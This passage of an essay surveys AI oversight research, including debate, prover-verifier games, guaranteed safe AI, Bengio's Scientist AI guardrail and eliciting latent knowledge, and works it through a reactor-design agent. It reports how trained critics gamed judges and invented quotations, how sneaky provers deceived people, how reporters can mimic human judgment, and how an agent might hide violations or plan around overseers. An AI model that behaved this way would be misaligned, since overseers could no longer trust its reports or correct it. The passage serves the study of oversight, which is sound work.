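In the other version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the answer. The impersonation didn't appear, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without the critic, at 74.7% against 72.6%, while training on the known right answers reached 77.3%. For a reactor, the stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because nobody would have an answer key for deciding when to stop training.

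The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the team limited them to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think this training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was criticising, though a reply from the first player partly offset this.

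By the end of training, the critic rarely conceded anything, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. A director with such a critic would hear objections to nearly every core, good or bad. She would learn little from the fact that it objected, and would have to check whether each objection held up.

### Arguments too long for anyone to find the flaw

A real debater may be unable to find the false claim in an opponent's argument, although a perfect debater always would, however much computation that took. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that this was a serious difficulty in tests where people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both sides knew the conclusion was false.

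Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can construct such an argument. The debater picks a smaller claim that would support the answer and is about 50% likely to be true even if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After enough steps, the debater is either defending something true or relying on false claims that sound reasonable.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it has factors, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which.

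Suppose the director's agent supports its claim about ten years of wear with 10,000 steps, one for each gap and flow speed, and one step is wrong. If the director checks 100 steps at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it. The critic can say only that there is probably an error somewhere. A sound core might need an argument just as long, and a dishonest critic could make the same complaint about it, so she would see much the same debate in both cases.

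The honest debater can't always avoid this by giving a shorter argument. An expert may be right to be 90% sure of something because of years of experience, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short enough, or that tolerate a few errors well enough, for debate to verify.

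One reply is to make the debaters write out their complete argument in a form people could judge, even though the judge reads only part of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol that requires this, but in which the honest side can win with a limited amount of computing.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the critic has to do. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the critic, called the estimator, gives each a probability without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

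Suppose the prover divides "the rods will survive ten years" into 40 claims that must all be true, and the estimator gives each a 97% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 30%.

To save its argument, the prover must show that particular claims deserve a probability above 97%, which it can do if it knows why they are true. If the argument has a flaw that neither player can find, the prover can't reliably show that any of the probabilities is wrong, so the argument fails and the critic no longer loses merely because it can't find the error.

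Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't greatly change the conclusion. A chain of 40 claims isn't stable, because the conclusion is 96% likely if each claim is 99.9% likely, but only 30% likely if each is 97% likely. The prover would do better with several independent kinds of evidence about wear, so that no single doubtful measurement decides the conclusion. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the core even if it is safe.

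This theorem assumes idealised players and a judge who answers the final small questions correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors later found and fixed it.

### Raising the penalty when detection is rare

If the director can check only a few steps, she can at least penalize the agent heavily when it is caught. Saunders proposed a penalty for this that grows as the chance of detection shrinks, and quoted the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who recommended the same for human offenders in 1789.

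Suppose an inspector checks one of the agent's 500 calculation files at random, and falsifying a file would earn the agent 3 extra points. Any penalty above 1,500 points then discourages falsification, even though the inspector reads only one file.

The penalty becomes much harder to use when detection is very rare. If the inspector would catch the falsehood once in a million submissions, the penalty has to exceed 3 million points. An agent that makes 100,000 attempts in training has only about a 10% chance of receiving it. If the agent learns only from the rewards it gets, it will usually learn that false files are always rewarded.

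The inspector's mistakes also become more damaging. If she wrongly condemns one honest submission in 10,000, honest submissions lose an average of 300 points each. If a good design gains 10 points, the agent does best by submitting nothing, or only designs so ordinary that nobody would question them.

Saunders noticed a related problem with an agent that writes essays and tries to avoid being accused of plagiarism. It might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because there are fewer books its essay could accidentally resemble. An agent that isn't sure whether its work breaks a rule also gains by making any violation harder to find.

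The director also has to estimate the chance of detection. If she believes it is one in 500 but the agent has found a hiding place where it is one in 50,000, the expected penalty is only 0.03 points. Saunders suggested using a deliberately low estimate. This protects her against hiding places, but it raises the penalty and so makes the inspector's mistakes more damaging.

### Writing for a weaker checker

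Another approach is to train the agent to write explanations that a much weaker system can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which developers train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. They reward a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that it accepts. Then they retrain the verifier on the new solutions and repeat.

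The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool. People with little time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the model on their reactions. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same process therefore also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, which developers have to keep away from real decisions.

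OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that training a model to write checkable solutions improved its accuracy only about half as much as training it purely to be correct. The follow-up *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. Training changes only the second model, so the solver stays as accurate as before. No human study has yet measured how much easier the rewritten solutions are to check.

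The director's firm could do the same with its agent's core calculations. A translator would rewrite them so that a junior engineer could check each line with ordinary software, and a sneaky prover would write similar reports for cores with known faults. If a calculation is wrong, a faithful translation should make the error easier to see.

But somebody has to label the verifier's training examples as correct or incorrect. That is easy for school mathematics, and possible for conventional cores with decades of operating records. No such records exist for the irregular pattern, so the firm would rely on a verifier trained on ordinary cores. That verifier might check every line of arithmetic and still be unable to recognise a kind of vibration that none of its examples contained.

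### Proof against a model of the plant

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a family of methods in which an AI system must come with a formal argument that it is safe. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

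A proof can be extremely hard to find, but a fairly small program can check it by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones. The director could therefore accept a proof from an agent she distrusts. She would have to trust only the checking program, the world model and the specification.

For a simple example, suppose the specification is that water covers the fuel for three days after shutdown, even if every pump fails. The reactor produces 50 megawatts of heat at full power. After shutdown, radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, but over the first three days this averages less than 1% of full power. The total heat is therefore at most

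0.5 million watts × 259,200 seconds ≈ 130 billion joules.

Boiling away a kilogram of water takes about 2.26 million joules, so this heat can boil off at most 57 tonnes. If a tank holds 60 tonnes more than is needed to cover the fuel, and all of it can flow down to the core by gravity, the fuel stays covered. The argument holds for every order in which the pumps could fail, so nobody has to simulate a billion billion combinations.

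The proof is about a model of the reactor, and the real reactor may differ from it. The calculation assumes that the tank doesn't leak and that no loose bolt blocks the pipe. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that nobody can model the physical world, or measure its starting state, well enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about it.

A valid proof can miss dangers outside its scope. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and it didn't cover information that leaks through the timing of operations. It remained valid after 2018, when other researchers revealed the Spectre attacks, which use such timing to steal data from most modern processors.

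Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, but reply that the model doesn't need to be exact. It can give a range for each uncertain quantity, and the proof must then hold across the whole range, much as the calculation above used 1% when the real figure is lower. The model can also contain probabilities, so the proof gives an upper limit on the chance of harm. And because the assumptions are written down, people can test them separately and install instruments that shut the plant down if a reading leaves the range the model allows.

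This is a good answer for the water tank, since physicists understand boiling very well and an engineer can inspect the pipe. It is less convincing for the rod pattern. The firm could assume a wide range for how the metal swells, but somebody has to know how wide to make it. If the range is too narrow, the proof means little, and if it is wide enough to be safe, there may be no proof that the core is acceptable. The director would at least learn from the refusal which measurement to pay for.

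### A guardrail that estimates the chance of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, has proposed using a separate AI system, which he calls Scientist AI, to judge an agent's actions. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. The system has no goals in the world. Developers train it to generate theories that explain the available data and to answer questions by weighting those theories by their probability. As a guardrail, it estimates the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit.

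Suppose the guardrail has three theories about the director's core:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of a serious accident if it is |
|---|---|---|
| The metal around the fuel swells evenly | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| The metal swells unevenly | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The narrow gaps make the rods shake violently | 1% | 3 in 10 |

The overall chance of an accident is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0031,

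or about one in 320. Nearly all of it comes from the least likely theory. If the limit is one in 10,000, the guardrail blocks the core, even though the theory it considers 90% likely says that the core is safe.

The firm then runs its trial with heated rods, and they vibrate 24 times a second. If a reading between 20 and 30 had a 90% chance under each of the first two theories but only a 2% chance under the third, the third theory's probability falls to about one in 4,500, and the chance of an accident drops to about one in 6,000. The guardrail still blocks the action, but more than half of the remaining risk now comes from uneven swelling, so the director knows what to test next.

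The average is unreliable if the guardrail has given the true theory too little weight. Bengio and several colleagues therefore worked out more cautious limits in 2024, using a theory that is plausible and predicts a high risk. If a weight of 1% were enough to make a theory plausible, a guardrail that used the worst plausible theory to assess the core would have started from a risk of 30%. This approach gives more protection but blocks many more safe actions.

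In every version, a theory that the system never generates has a probability of zero, so the calculation misses any damage to the core that only that theory would predict. A real guardrail would also use a neural network to approximate these sums, and the network would make errors. An agent that searches through thousands of designs for one that passes would tend to find designs that pass because of those errors, just as it finds designs the director overrates. Bengio argues that more computing power should improve the approximation, but it also improves the agent's search.

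### Predictions recorded before a test

All these methods eventually depend on what the physical reactor does. The director can best use the reactor's behavior as a check if the agent writes down what it expects before anyone sees the result.

Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the agent's theory of vibration is right. The agent gives her a clear, fluent explanation. It would do so 95% of the time if the theory were right and 90% of the time if it were wrong, because it is good at writing explanations. The probability that the theory is right becomes

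0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

The agent also predicts that the rods will vibrate 20 to 30 times a second, when her specialist would have expected almost anything between 5 and 105. If the theory is right, the reading falls in that range 90% of the time, and if it is wrong, about 10% of the time. A correct prediction therefore raises the probability to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%.

The prediction is stronger evidence because it could easily have failed. If the agent had predicted only that the rods would vibrate between 5 and 105 times a second, the specialist would have learned nothing from its success. She would also have learned little if she had already expected 25, since many theories would then agree on that number. For the same reason, a narrow prediction can reveal more than a long run of trouble-free tests, which on its own only limits the failure rate to about 3/n, where n is the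 number of tests.

The director could let the critic choose what to predict. In 1818 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a competition with a theory that light is a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, thought light consisted of particles. He calculated that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, which seemed absurd to him. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and saw the spot. The test was especially convincing because Fresnel's opponent had picked the case where the theory looked most likely to fail.

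Predictions can also test whether the agent understands its design or merely found it by search. The director's specialist moves a few rods at random, and the agent must predict which of 20 rods will become hottest before anyone runs the simulator. If it gets eight out of ten patterns right, it almost certainly wasn't guessing. It might still be using a crude rule, such as picking the rod beside the narrowest gap, so the specialist should include patterns where that rule gives the wrong answer. The test takes little effort, but it shows only that the agent understands the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a vibration, the agent can predict its output perfectly and still be wrong about the reactor.

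Nuclear engineers already run blind tests of their software. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised exercises in which teams predict the result of an experiment before they see the measurements. In one, the teams calculated how water would flow through a five-by-five bundle of rods in a Korean laboratory. A team that sees the measurements first can adjust its software to match them, perhaps without realising it.

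The agent can still make its record look better than it is. It might offer 200 predictions, most of them easy to get right, and draw attention to the successes. The director should choose the quantities herself, count every failure, and give the sealed predictions to someone who doesn't work with the agent. She should also decide in advance what result would make her refuse, because after spending £2 million on a trial she will be tempted to accept a reading of 33 as close enough to 30.

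The operators can use the same procedure each time they raise the power. Before they go from 5% to 20%, the agent predicts every important temperature and lists the effects that should become noticeable for the first time. A match at low power is still little evidence that the predictions will hold at full power, as Hanford's xenon showed.

The prediction of how much the metal will swell over ten years is the hardest to test before the reactor starts. Engineers can put samples of the metal in a research reactor with a stronger flow of neutrons, where they receive ten years' worth in one or two. But metal can swell differently when it is damaged faster, so the specialist has to correct the result using a theory of swelling, and that theory needs testing too. The inspections every two years would let the director compare the actual swelling directly with the agent's predictions, but only after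 the reactor had started.

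## Finding out what the agent knows by looking inside it

The agent may contain some of the information the director needs before start-up. While its neural network works on a plan, it calculates millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, and developers can record all of them. If the developers could also interpret these numbers, the director could learn what the agent knows about the swelling metal without relying on its explanation or on written reasoning that may omit what influenced the design.

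In the 2019 exchange, Christiano's standard for informed oversight was that the overseer must know every particular thing the agent knows. Having more expertise overall than the agent isn't enough.

### Knowing at least as much as the agent

Christiano turned this standard into a definition in *Towards formalizing universality*. Let X be any quantity, such as the temperature of the hottest rod. The overseer's estimate of it is O[X] and the agent's is G[X]. Someone else, say a regulator, hears about both and forms her own expectation, E. From her point of view, the overseer "epistemically dominates" the agent if, for every X,

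E[X | Φ] = E[O[X] | Φ],

where Φ is any simple fact about what the overseer and the agent believe.

Suppose the overseer's estimate is 600 degrees, and the regulator then learns that the agent's calculations imply 750. If the overseer dominates the agent, the regulator still expects about 600, because the overseer has already allowed for whatever led the agent to 750. If she instead raises her estimate, she thinks the agent has noticed something the overseer missed.

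The definition needs a way to decide what an agent believes, even if the agent never states its beliefs. Christiano allows any reasonable method. For example, an observer could assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out from its moves how much it values a pawn. An observer could also examine how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program prints 1 when given 113,327, and would have printed 0 if that number had not been prime, it knows in this sense that the number is prime.

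Even an overseer who has all the agent's calculations may not recognise what they imply. Christiano imagined a system that simulates a room with two people in it, atom by atom. The simulation contains a lot of information about the people, but somebody has to work out which atoms make up a person. If the director's agent modelled the metal around the fuel in the same way, it could predict a crack without having a concept of one. Christiano suggested searching for ways to match parts of the model to human concepts, and keeping the match that best explains other known facts. He hoped this would not be much harder than finding the model itself, but he called the discussion speculative.

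The commenter who proposed the explanation rule asked whether the overseer has to reverse-engineer the whole model, or only enough of it to rule out malign behaviour, which might be a lot easier. Christiano answered that the overseer has to find out which facts the model knows, whether or not they have anything to do with malice, but doesn't have to understand everything it does. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data better than a person could by hand, but probably doesn't know anything that the person doesn't.

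So the director's experts could ignore how the agent stores its multiplication tables. But they would have to keep examining the agent even after ruling out bad intentions, because a fact about swelling metal is just as important if the agent means well.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report its latent knowledge, which is information that it uses but doesn't state. Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief can take the diamond and make the camera show a fake one.

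In the reactor version, a part of the agent called the predictor forecasts what the control-room instruments will show if the firm follows a plan. The director approves plans whose forecast readings look good. Under one plan, the temperature readings stay normal only because the region that overheats has no sensor. The predictor probably has to compute that this region gets too hot in order to forecast the plant's other readings accurately.

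Developers then add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Does any part of the core exceed 600 degrees?" They train the reporter on plans simple enough for engineers to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully about complicated ones.

Training could produce a reporter that finds the predictor's representation of the temperature and translates it into words. Christiano and his co-authors call this the direct translator. Training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what an engineer would conclude from the predicted instrument readings.

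| Plan | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The core stays cool and has sensors everywhere | "No" | "No" |
| The core overheats beside a sensor | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The core overheats where there is no sensor | "Yes" | "No" |

Engineers can be sure of the answer only for the first two plans, so only those appear in training. Both reporters answer them perfectly, so their scores don't favor either one. Mistakes by the engineers make the problem worse. If they mislabel 50 of 10,000 training plans, the direct translator is marked wrong for its correct answers on those 50, while a good enough human simulator copies the mistakes and gets a perfect score.

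The firm could install more sensors. Christiano and colleagues recommend that anyway, but they worry that adding sensors would stop working against plans that are sophisticated enough. They also dislike the idea of having to keep adding sensors to protect people from their own AI system.

### Trying to train the wrong reporter away

The Center's researchers studied the problem as a game in which one person proposes a training method and another looks for a case where it fails. The case only has to be possible, so their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail in practice.

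One proposal is to include harder cases in training. Suppose an engineer could plant 100 kinds of fault in a design. She plants one and labels the answer herself. A colleague reviews the design, checks for three other kinds, finds nothing and calls the core safe. A reporter that imitates this colleague gets the answer wrong, so training will discourage it. But a reporter can still answer every training case correctly by imitating a colleague who checks for all 100. That reporter would miss a danger that depends on physics no engineer knows, which is the kind of danger the director needs help with.

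AI assistants could teach the engineers more physics so that they can label more cases, but the assistants may not be able to teach everything the agent knows. Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network may be a cheaper way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science. For example, a system that predicts how a protein folds might cost far less to train than one that can also explain why. If the firm can afford only a system that predicts how its rods behave, its agent will know things that no assistant can teach the engineers.

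The engineers might instead have an AI system find whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, and adopt that. In the worst case, nothing in that model corresponds to a rod or a temperature, so they couldn't use it to label the answers. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

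The other approach keeps the same training questions but penalises reporters that work in a suspicious way. A human simulator has to contain a full model of how engineers think, while a translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. A penalty for complexity should therefore favour the translator, unless the predictor is so large and strange that translating it is more complicated than simulating a human. A penalty for computing time has a similar weakness, but the researchers thought it more promising because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

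Developers could also penalise reporters that rely on the end of the predictor's calculation. A human simulator seems to need the final instrument readings, which the predictor calculates after the core's temperature. But if a plan leaves out the sensor, the predictor can establish early that the director will see nothing wrong, perhaps long before it works out whether the core overheats. A bad reporter can use this to answer "no" even sooner than an honest one.

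The Center later collected more proposals through a prize contest. One was to reward reporters whose answers depend heavily on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator mostly ignores it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the stories an engineer would find plausible. Its answers vary widely with that state but are no more truthful.

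Perhaps the most natural check for the director is to compare the reporter's answers across plans. If two cores are identical except that one lacks a sensor, and the reporter says only the one with the sensor is hot, it is probably describing what she would see. The researchers objected that a bad reporter could learn to keep its stories consistent. That would at least be harder than answering each question separately, and at some point honesty might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

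In 2021 the researchers were optimistic. They expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either solving the problem or understanding clearly why it is hard. Nobody has yet found a method that works in their worst case.

### Experiments on knowledge that models don't state

Experimenters have worked on easier versions, in which they know the right answers and can check what they recover. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a language model's activations that behaves like truth. They took yes-or-no questions and gave the model each one twice, once answered "yes" and once "no". A small program, called a probe, gave the two versions probabilities p and q of being true. The researchers trained the probe to minimise

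(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. The probe was trained without any labels for correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly.

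Other things besides truth fit this formula. In 2023 Farquhar, Varma and other researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the method on film reviews and added the opinion of a fictional person named Alice. The probe often learned to detect Alice's opinion of the film instead of the reviewer's, so it had found something close to a human simulator, with Alice as the human.

Alex Mallen and colleagues tested whether a probe can generalise from easy questions to hard ones, as the director's reporter must. They trained language models to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on activations from truthful cases and applied them to Bob's. The models' own answers were worse at separating true statements from false ones in Bob's cases than in Alice's, and the best kind of probe closed 89% of that gap. On questions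 harder than those used to train the probe, it closed 75%. This is encouraging, but these models still had to work out the truth to answer correctly for Alice. An agent that never needs the temperature of a region may not calculate it.

Models also fail to state facts that nobody trained them to hide. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three language models factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and tested how reliably different methods ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. A probe on the models' activations did this better than any method based on their outputs, by 40% on average. For some questions, the probe ranked the answers perfectly even though the model never produced the correct one in 1,000 attempts. Training the probe required known answers, which the director doesn't have for ten years of swelling.

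Other probes are designed to detect deception. Apollo Research reported in 2025 that a probe on a Llama model caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses when set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chats. If the director's agent wrote 10,000 reports and 20 were deceptive, a probe that did equally well would catch nearly all 20 and also flag about 100 honest ones. Her experts could read all of these roughly 120 reports. But an agent that mistakenly believes the metal swells evenly isn't deceiving anyone by reporting it, so the probe probably wouldn't flag the report.

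Prompting a model can sometimes reveal more than looking inside it. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, tailored its advice to a female user but denied knowing her sex. In most of the tests, the best way to learn the secret was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue.

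Very few experiments have recovered something that people didn't already know. One involved AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted patterns from its activations that were missing from games between people, and chose positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in these positions, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to measure the benefit reliably, but the result suggests that experts can sometimes learn an unfamiliar concept from inside a machine. The researchers could check the players' moves against those of AlphaZero, which plays far better than any person, whereas the director can't test an idea about rod vibration because nobody has built the reactor.

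### Estimating how often an agent would fail

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on a different use of a model's internal workings. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, describes an attempt to calculate from them how often a model would do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen in a test.

As with reactors, a clean test record can't rule out rare failures. An agent that makes one disastrous decision in every 10 million has a 99% chance of passing all of 100,000 tests.

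The Center's rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. The account illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, each of which has either an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose a mathematician tests 1,000 of them and finds 530 with an even number and 470 with an odd number. If she assumes that the rest are similar, she will estimate that the first group is larger by about 64 million. The Center would start from an argument that the two groups should be roughly equal and add only the surplus she has seen, giving an estimate of 60, which is much closer to the truth.

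Training has shaped an agent's decisions too heavily for such a simple balance argument to work. The researchers therefore want to watch the training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and use these records to correct the estimate. They doubt that anyone could always make this correction from the finished model alone, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would.

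If the method worked, each fact the model learned would also enter the estimate of harm. In the account's example, a model learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but ruin the ozone layer. The estimate would then rise, even if no human overseer knew the chemistry. The method would not have helped in 1930 if the only facts available were the ones Midgley had.

Most of the methods for finding out what an agent knows by looking inside it don't exist yet. The researchers have a method for simple networks that beats testing on average over networks with random weights, but an agent's weights come from training. According to the account, they don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". They have also spent little time on inputs from the real world.

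A related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to find out why a model's outputs normally look good and raise an alarm when one looks good for a different reason. A core's readings are usually normal because the core is cool. If the agent forecasts normal readings for a new core because no sensor is in the hot region, the detector should flag the forecast, even if nobody had thought about sensors. In Mallen's experiments, a simple detector of this general kind gave a randomly chosen untruthful case a higher anomaly score than a truthful one 94% of the time.

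The director would need a detector that still worked when an agent's search produced a core unlike any in its training. According to the Alignment Research Center account, nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. The work is mostly on hold, although some of the author's colleagues remain optimistic.

### Thoughts the agent never has

Even perfect access to an agent's thoughts wouldn't reveal a danger it never thought about. Wentworth made this argument in 2022 with the example of the Hawaii chaff flower. The plant died out because people built things nearby without thinking about how to keep it alive, though they had no plan to kill it. He expects an AI that changes the world on a large scale to be dangerous to people in the same way. An overseer who searched its thoughts for a plan to kill people would find nothing, and would have to predict the side effects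 herself.

Several people replied that a dangerous AI would have to think about people. Buck said that people will try to notice if an AI is gaining power, and that the most obvious way they could fail is if the AI stops them from noticing. To do that, it has to think about what they will notice. He accepted that a powerful enough AI could ignore human resistance, as people building a house ignore ants, but thought this much less likely.

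Rohin Shah added that an AI whose computers people can switch off must avoid many easy plans because they would reveal its aims. If it doesn't think about this when choosing a plan, training must have taught it to avoid such plans, and an overseer might have seen that happen. Wentworth replied to Buck that they disagreed mainly about how powerful the AI would be. He expects it to be so far ahead of people that it would have little need to plan around what they do.

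The replies are fairly convincing about an AI that takes control of the world, because people would resist and the agent would have to think about them. They help much less with an ordinary side effect. Suppose the agent plans to cool the reactor with river water upstream of a trout farm. The trout can't interfere, so the agent has no reason to think about them. It may know that the water will leave the plant eight degrees warmer, and also know what temperature kills trout, without combining the two facts. A reporter that reads out only what the agent has already worked out won't mention the farm. If the explanation rule makes the agent list the effects on everyone downstream, the agent has to do the calculation, and the reporter can then read the result.

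A participant, leogao, distinguished between an AI that realises its plan will cause harm but doesn't care and one that doesn't realise it. Eliciting latent knowledge would expose the harm only in the first case. Some AIs of the second kind are negligent, like the agent with the trout, because they could have worked out the harm. Others would have missed it however hard they tried, and leogao considered those failures basically unavoidable.

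### When there is no knowledge to find

If the irregular rod pattern came from a blind search, the agent may know no more than the director about whether the rods will shake. Christiano's method makes this precise by asking how an output depends on the facts. The simulator leaves out vibration, so the search would have chosen the same pattern whether or not real rods would shake themselves apart. Neither the agent nor the pattern contains any information about that danger. The pattern does contain information about neutrons, because the search would have chosen a different one if the simulated neutrons had behaved differently. Engineers can recover some of that information by moving one rod at a time.

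Epistemic domination is therefore easy to achieve here but of little use. If the agent knows nothing about vibration in uneven gaps, an overseer who is equally ignorant of it already knows as much as the agent. She meets the standard, but the safety of people living near the works depends on how well she understands the reactor.

Looking inside could still show the director that the agent is ignorant. Suppose the agent writes that it chose the spacing to limit vibration. Engineers could change the vibration data it receives and see whether its internal calculations and choice of spacing change. If nothing changes, the agent made up the reason afterwards, and the director knows she needs the trial with heated rods.

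She also has to be careful how she uses what she finds. As leogao pointed out, if people stop an AI whenever they learn that its plan would cause harm, it has an incentive to look for plans whose harm it can't foresee. A search can lead to such plans without any such motive, just as it favoured the flaws that a hired expert missed. If the director rejects every design whose flaw the agent recognises, any flawed design she accepts has a flaw that neither of them knows about.
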